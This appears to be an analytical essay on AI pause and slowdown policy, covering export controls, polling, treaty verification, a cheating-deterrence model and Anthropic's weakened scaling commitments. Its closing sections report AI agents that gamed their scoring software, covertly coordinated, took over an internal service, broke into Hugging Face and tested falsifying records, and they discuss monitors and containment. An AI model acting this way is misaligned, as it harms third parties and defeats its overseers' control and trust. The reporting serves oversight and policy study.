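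John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes that the other will slow down too. Monitoring could help to build that trust if both governments were willing to accept mutual limits. But Trump's remarks suggest that he may want the United States to stay ahead whatever China does, in which case even perfect proof of Chinese compliance might not persuade him to slow down.

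### Do export controls help or hurt?

People who want AI to slow down disagree about American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Supporters argue that the restrictions lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States slow down for longer without being overtaken. The United States could also offer to relax them in return for a treaty. Opponents think the restrictions make a treaty less likely by convincing China that America wants to dominate it. They also think the restrictions encourage China to build a chip industry that other countries can't influence.

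A simple calculation shows why this depends on how likely a treaty is. Let t be the chance of a treaty, T the extra time a treaty would provide, and L the length of the American lead. If the United States spends its whole lead on slowing down whenever no treaty exists, the expected extra time is

t × T + (1 − t) × L

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would provide ten years and that export controls would double the lead from six months to twelve. The last column shows how likely a treaty must still be with the controls in place for them to be worthwhile.

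| Chance of a treaty without controls | Expected extra time without controls | Chance that must remain with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.7 months | 0% |
| 10% | 17.4 months | 5% |
| 20% | 28.8 months | 15.6% |
| 40% | 51.6 months | 36.7% |

Someone who gives a treaty a 5% chance should support the controls even if they would eliminate that chance, while someone who gives it a 40% chance should oppose them if they would lower that chance by more than about three percentage points. This is another way beliefs about feasibility can be self-fulfilling, since people who are pessimistic about a treaty may support measures that make one even less likely.

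The calculation overstates the case for export controls in one respect, because it assumes the government will use its lead to slow down. Trump said he wants to keep the lead. If he would never use it to slow down, a longer lead gives safety researchers no extra time. Amodei would still have a reason to support the controls, since he fears what an authoritarian government might do with the most advanced AI.

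The Cold War offers some support for Amodei's view that the United States can restrict exports and negotiate at the same time. Western countries limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the talks that produced the first missile treaties. But those restrictions covered technology in general, whereas current export controls target AI chips, which would probably be the main subject of an AI treaty. China might reasonably ask why it should accept limits on computing power from a country that already restricts its access to chips.

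### What American voters want

Americans have long told pollsters that they favour caution about AI, but their support depends on whether they are asked about safety rules, slower development or a halt.

| Survey of US adults | Sample | What people supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
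| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Strong regulation of advanced AI | 73% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on some AI research | 51% |

In the Gallup survey, only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. This shows that most people would accept slower progress to get safety rules, but not that they would choose slower progress for its own sake. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its survey warrants some caution. Its 64% also combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. Neither group necessarily wants companies to stop today, since people can oppose superhuman AI and believe it is still far away.

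The 2023 survey's question was the closest of these to asking about a halt, and it found the least support, with 25% opposed. The pollster YouGov had recently found 58–61% in favour using several other wordings. Rethink Priorities thought the more neutral wording of its own question might explain the difference. If so, up to a tenth of the public changes its answer when the wording changes, which suggests many people don't have firm views on a pause.

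These surveys all predate the events of 2026, which may have made people more worried and more certain. Even so, a majority in a survey is far from a political majority. Pollsters did not ask people whether they would vote against a candidate over AI, or still support a halt if it cost them money or let China catch up. A senator who expects a few angry donors and few grateful voters has little reason to act on a 64% majority. Campaigners can change that by persuading people who already agree with them to care more, which may be easier than changing minds.

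### Does demanding a halt help moderate measures?

Advocates of a halt sometimes argue that they help incrementalists even when they fail, because compulsory outside testing looks like a reasonable compromise next to a demand to stop all frontier development. Incrementalists worry that officials will instead treat everyone who warns about AI as an extremist and reject the testing as well. Sociologists call both possibilities "radical flank effects".

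Both sides can cite recent American politics. Seven months after the 2023 open letter demanded a pause, Biden signed an executive order that required much less. But ChatGPT had also brought AI to the attention of millions of people in those months, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed. In 2026, Amodei asked only for slower progress, but his moderation evidently didn't protect him, since Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman", a figure whom Trump's supporters love to attack. An incrementalist might answer that he was attacked because people associated him with more radical campaigners, but his critics also had the simpler motive of opposing any slowdown.

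Other movements provide better evidence. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People who read about a radical group became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than from a radical agenda. These tactics made the moderates seem more reasonable by contrast.

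A study of a real protest found a similar result. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked a major motorway for several days. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group. This was a correlation, so something else might explain part of it.

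Neither result transfers easily to AI. Advocates of a halt mostly combine a radical demand with conventional tactics, such as open letters, books and meetings with legislators. In the experiments, a radical demand alone didn't help the moderates. The experiments don't suggest that it would harm them either, so this research doesn't support the common fear that pause advocates discredit everyone else any more than it supports the hope that they help.

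Both studies also measured public opinion, whereas incrementalists mostly worry about losing the trust of officials and company leaders. A few hundred of these people may matter more than millions of voters when a government decides whether to regulate, and they may react differently from the public. A legislator who privately favours compulsory testing might welcome a noisy campaign for a halt because it makes testing easier to defend, but might also avoid every AI safety group if opponents could use a photograph of them together in an election advertisement.

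The wording of the demand can reduce this conflict. Team Human's call for a global slowdown is broad enough for incrementalists and pause advocates to campaign together. But a government could satisfy such a demand with very little. If it announced another round of talks and a voluntary limit on speed, many of the campaign's supporters might stop campaigning, and those who wanted a halt would have to start again with fewer people.

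## Could a halt be verified and enforced?

Even if two governments both wanted to stop AI development, each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for the honest government to respond.

### What would inspectors look for?

Chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to track, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the process requires. Inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories to the data centers where companies install them.

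Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip policy researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become difficult below 100.

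Inside a data centre, inspectors must distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users). With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so connecting them with slow cables would make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat some of the work the owner had declared and compare the results.

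Research that makes training more efficient leaves much less physical evidence, so inspectors would have to focus on the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and a few hundred of them may be critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track their job changes and protect those who report violations.

### A treaty that stops AI near its 2025 level

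The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 covers all of this. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
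| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |

The treaty would let people keep using existing models but train them further only with up to 10²³ FLOP. Its limits are low compared with the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier when the treaty was written, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty limits compute as a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

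Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

| H100s in a cluster | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | When authorities would have registered such clusters |
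|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | First day |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | First day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

The draft gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, which is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. But the smallest clusters also take the longest to cause harm.

The treaty would forbid research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each government would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

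Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's executive council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. The council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both to also rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide how to respond without proof.

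Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

### Plan A: slow down first, pause later

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different agreement, Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They develop AI under joint regulation until it matches the top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, calls the joint regulation the "linchpin".

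Plan A gives up much less than a halt at the 2025 level would. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Under both proposals, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. But Plan A would make AI research transparent, while the other treaty would forbid much of it. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason for transparency in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would make secret progress harder, though it would also help whichever country was behind catch up.

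Pausing later makes the inspectors' job harder. By 2035 both countries would already have AI that could do expert research, and Scher and colleagues warn that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. An agreement in 2029 would also come too late on Kokotajlo's latest forecast. The group's call for an immediate American pause fits that forecast better.

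### Why a secret programme becomes more dangerous

The amount of monitoring a pause needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving AI but continue safety research. Each can secretly break the pause, and a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme. Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value, the same for both countries.

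| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival cheats | 0.6 |

Successful cheating gains 0.7 over honesty, while discovery leads to a race and costs 1.5. If q is the chance that monitoring exposes the cheating in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

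This holds when q is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%, so a moderate chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that weighs the outcomes this way.

Monitors have as long to discover a secret programme as the cheater needs to catch up. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than the six-month gap between them because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer, so its progress slows. If monitoring would expose a secret programme at a constant rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. With 12 months available, that is 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

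But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the example their compute doubles every six months. A follower that begins cheating in the second year has far more chips than it had at the start, while the leader's AI is no better. The follower then catches up faster, so inspectors have less time to detect the cheating.

| Month in which cheating starts | Time to catch up | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
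|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs so much that both countries would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. But Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

Monitoring matters even more when the two countries have equal compute. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, so the agreement could never begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin. These results give supporters of chip export controls another argument, because a rival with fewer chips needs longer to profit from cheating.

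Several measures would make an agreement last longer. In the main example, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, and until month 25.5 if the follower makes a verified promise to match the leader's safety research. But a two-month delay in responding to cheating shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the time to catch up would no longer shrink. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on annual chip production for a similar reason.

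Gan chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. If all that matters is reaching the final level of AI first, the follower gains much less, because the leader restarts on schedule and still gets there first.

Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Someone who thinks a single secret success could kill everyone would want the higher standard, but neither country in the example would pay for that much monitoring.

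However, fear of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. The value of 3.2 assumes that a successful secret programme has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the cheater's gains too. If governments put that chance at 34%, cheating would be worth 2.5, the same as honesty. How much verification a halt needs therefore depends partly on whether leaders believe pause advocates' warnings.

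### Could governments lose the ability to stop?

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments might decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the means to do it. Barnett is also a co-author of the treaty described above, so the paper isn't independent support for its design. It points to four trends:

- Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading AI chips to more places. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.
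- Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across many separate sites, which could let someone use clusters too small to monitor.
- The leading companies are racing to automate AI research. A ban that works by keeping track of human researchers would then achieve little.
- Models are becoming more capable, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of one.

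The last trend may be the most serious. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and the largest open models occupy only about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. If its developer published it or a thief copied it, governments might be unable to contain it.

Barnett considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a method. Smuggled chips are difficult but not impossible to recover. Governments would have no clear signal that they were about to lose control, so they should preserve the option of a halt early.

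Someone who opposes a halt today can still support preparing for one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will later have good reason to stop, that stopping would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that preparing now raises the chance of a workable halt from 30% to 70%. Preparing then lowers the expected risk by 0.2 × 0.4 × 10, or 0.8 percentage points, which is a large reduction for some chip tracking and research. Someone who expects governments to misuse the power to enforce a halt, or to halt AI for bad reasons, would estimate a smaller net benefit.

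A government that wanted to slow AI development rather than halt it, and to trust a rival to do the same, would still have to know who had the chips and what they were training. Amodei's plan to coordinate with authoritarian states therefore needs better verification nearly as much as a halt does.

### Cheaper training and hidden facilities

Any fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as methods improve. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under the treaty's limit in about two years, and under the level that requires monitoring in a little over six. At the faster rate, the model would fit under the limit in seven months and under the monitoring level in 20.

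Governments can keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts test models broadly and adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. But each reduction brings more harmless activity under the rules, so Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea.

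Research restrictions would slow the problem but not end it. Half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, which is below the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. A treaty of this kind could plausibly hold for several years. Anyone confident that it would hold for decades must believe that small groups working in secret, perhaps with help from AI researchers, won't discover much.

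Hidden data centres are a smaller problem at first. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the legal limit in 12 days, but would need more than three years for a training run a hundred times that limit. A cluster of 10,000 could do the larger run in four months, but intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of roughly that size. They might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that they were not hiding chips. Military sites would be harder to check, because governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. However, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually allowed intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites, despite deep distrust.

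### Would enforcement risk a war?

A treaty that permits air strikes on data centres could start the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. A government might act on faulty intelligence, or use the treaty as an excuse to attack a rival. The draft asks members not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but the country that was struck may do so anyway.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against dangerous weapons programmes, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also argue that clear rules make misuse of force less likely. Under their rules, an attacker must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and take no territory.

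Those precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to what the United States would do if it caught China cheating, or the reverse. Between those two, the penalty in Gan's model is more believable because the honest country just resumes development. That avoids a war but restarts the race, so it protects the world only if the threat is enough to prevent cheating. Export controls would be the main tool against smaller countries, which can't yet make the chips themselves.

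### The surveillance objection

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

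Hodak's phrase seems exaggerated for the pause Hendrycks described. The largest training runs take place in a few enormous buildings, and governments already watch dangerous or sensitive businesses closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present, but neither practice has created a surveillance state.

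The objection is much stronger against a halt designed to last. Governments would need to restrict research, which means questioning scientists, following their careers and punishing some of them for what they publish or teach. If training needed little enough computing power, people could also build dangerous AI on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

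They argue that the present course threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects companies to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects it decades from now, since the monitoring would begin immediately to prevent a distant danger. Hodak's objection also supports acting early in one respect, because a halt that begins while training still needs huge data centres can avoid monitoring ordinary people for longer than one that begins after methods have improved.

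### Steps both sides could support

The first steps towards a verified halt can be taken while AI development continues. Barnett recommends that new chips report their location, that companies tell the government about their chip stocks, their models' capabilities and any serious incidents, and that governments fund research on monitoring. Several of these measures resemble the disclosure and outside testing that Amodei wants the law to require. The company employees who signed the July statement also asked for this kind of preparation.

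Research on monitoring is urgent because it takes time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. A government that didn't start this research until it wanted a halt would have to either send people to watch the chips or switch the chips off.

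The United States and China could also begin by exchanging information. Scher and colleagues suggest annual confidential reports on the most powerful AI systems, the locations of large data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States will propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A warning system wouldn't reveal a secret training run, but officials who share accident reports would know whom to contact if they suspected one.

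The two sides are less likely to agree on keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. Barnett would do this through export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would reopen the dispute over whether such controls drive China away from a treaty.

A joint trial of verification would be more informative than another round of declarations. Each country could let the other's inspectors into one commercial data centre to try to identify which chips were training models. If the inspectors failed even with the owner's help, a treaty that lets existing models keep running would look unworkable, and its supporters would have to ask for the chips to be switched off. If they succeeded, opponents could no longer reject a halt as unverifiable.

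## Can the companies' own safety work be trusted?

Amodei's plan leaves most safety work to the frontier companies, with outsiders checking it. People who distrust the companies may doubt their sincerity, their freedom to act while rivals keep going, or their ability to detect danger in time. These doubts call for different remedies. A law that binds every company would help a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind, but it would help much less if nobody at the company can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

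### The race to the top

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. He calls this a race to the top. Rivals can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff and customers also gives rivals a reason to match Anthropic's practices.

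Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This should work best for practices that cost companies little to copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023, although governments were also asking for such policies. Pausing a training run costs far more, and a rival might prefer to lose a few recruits than do the same.

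Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff. His main objection is that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks accelerating the field in exchange for better safety is a poor trade when even the best company's standard is inadequate, especially since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence the others.

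Other companies could prevent a catastrophe by copying Anthropic if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small. But if the best current methods would fail on superintelligence, the whole industry could copy them and still fail, and the failure would come sooner.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy included a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped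 that commitment in February 2026. The table is based on the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the commitment, but replaced tests fixed in advance with a broader argument that a model is far from dangerous |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
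| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the unconditional commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the February rewrite the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and says it can't commit on its own to the second set. Its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated research.

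| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
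| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the race most people in this debate expect. Amodei himself says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a secure lead. The promise in the second row no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

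The rewrite mattered within months. METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold for automated research. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to have the required safeguards or stop when a model crossed a threshold. The new policy instead requires an outsider to review any heavily redacted risk report, and lets Anthropic continue unless one of its conditional promises applies.

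On 8 July, a week before the date of those models, Anthropic had also changed the threshold. It no longer counts as crossed if AI assistance only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress steady. The company explained that it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The explanation is reasonable, but the company changed its own threshold when it might have been about to cross it.

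### How each side reads the change

Anthropic argues in its defence that no company controls the total risk. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Critics can answer that a promise to stop is most useful when keeping it would require a sacrifice, and that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had sacrificed anything.

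*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the rewritten policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. It accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One reader replied in the comments that employees had given that impression on more than a dozen occasions, telling the reader that the policy was an explicit commitment, unlike any vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities.

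In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitment and now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If the race to the top works because companies follow each other's example, they can also follow each other in weakening their promises.

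Anthropic's rewrite is weak evidence about its sincerity, since a company that wanted to deceive people could have kept the promise on paper and broken it in secret. It is much stronger evidence about the effect of competition, because the company best known for promising to stop has concluded that it can't commit to stopping alone. Pause advocates have long expected this, and Anthropic now agrees with them that outside bodies should govern all the frontier developers.

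OpenAI's experience is a partial exception. Its Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, committed it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development in response to safety concerns.

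So a voluntary commitment can slow a company down even in a close race. But OpenAI stopped only part of its work and decided for itself when to resume, and outside researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra by early October. The company also announced plans to revise the framework. People will learn more about its intentions from whether the new version still requires it to stop at the Critical level than they did from the two-week partial pause.

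### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI paused a few weeks after its agents attacked another company. In July, it was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The tests included tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, and some were impossible.

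*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did instead of giving up. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work and looked for a general way to trick the software that scored their answers. Some ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the group.

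About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They broke into parts of the company's systems and reached a limited amount of private data. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat. The attack was also pointless, because many already had answers that would have passed. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers.

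OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
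| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
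| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI was better at detecting warning signs than at acting on them. Staff saw the forbidden messages more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about them or understand why they mattered. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents had got out.

### What the incident showed about safeguards

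Safeguards OpenAI already had would probably have made a large difference, which is the most encouraging result for incrementalists. When the company reran the tests with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its automatic review system also flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on records of the incident. But OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and testing, because it considered other work riskier.

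It now monitors every such test of models at least as capable as Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a considerable expense for a company racing its competitors, but small compared with the cost of stopping.

Pause advocates can point to how little the agents did to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents ran small tests of falsifying records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool the scoring software. They left their reasoning visible. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during the training of a model that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. The company discovered this only when it looked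 again after the incident, knowing what to look for. A more capable model that concealed its reasoning might leave no evidence to find.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei describes similar but less severe incidents across the industry, and thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major companies, of agents acting against their developers' intentions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent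 more such incidents as agents become more capable.

These incidents weaken the claim that companies can contain their models with current methods. They are weaker evidence that the companies are insincere about safety, because OpenAI let outsiders investigate and published a detailed account of its own mistakes.

### How much can outsiders check?

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what invited outsiders can and can't do. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI twice invited them back when they noted gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

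OpenAI set the dates the three investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It had cut off access to the research model, so they couldn't question it. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the investigation's scope. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

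Wijk and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but any evaluator who needs a company's permission to return faces the same pressure.

Embedded evaluators could reduce some of these problems, since they would be present before an incident. Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with some. But the redactions to METR's October assessment showed that evaluators can have access to information without being free to publish it, and the public benefits only if they have both.

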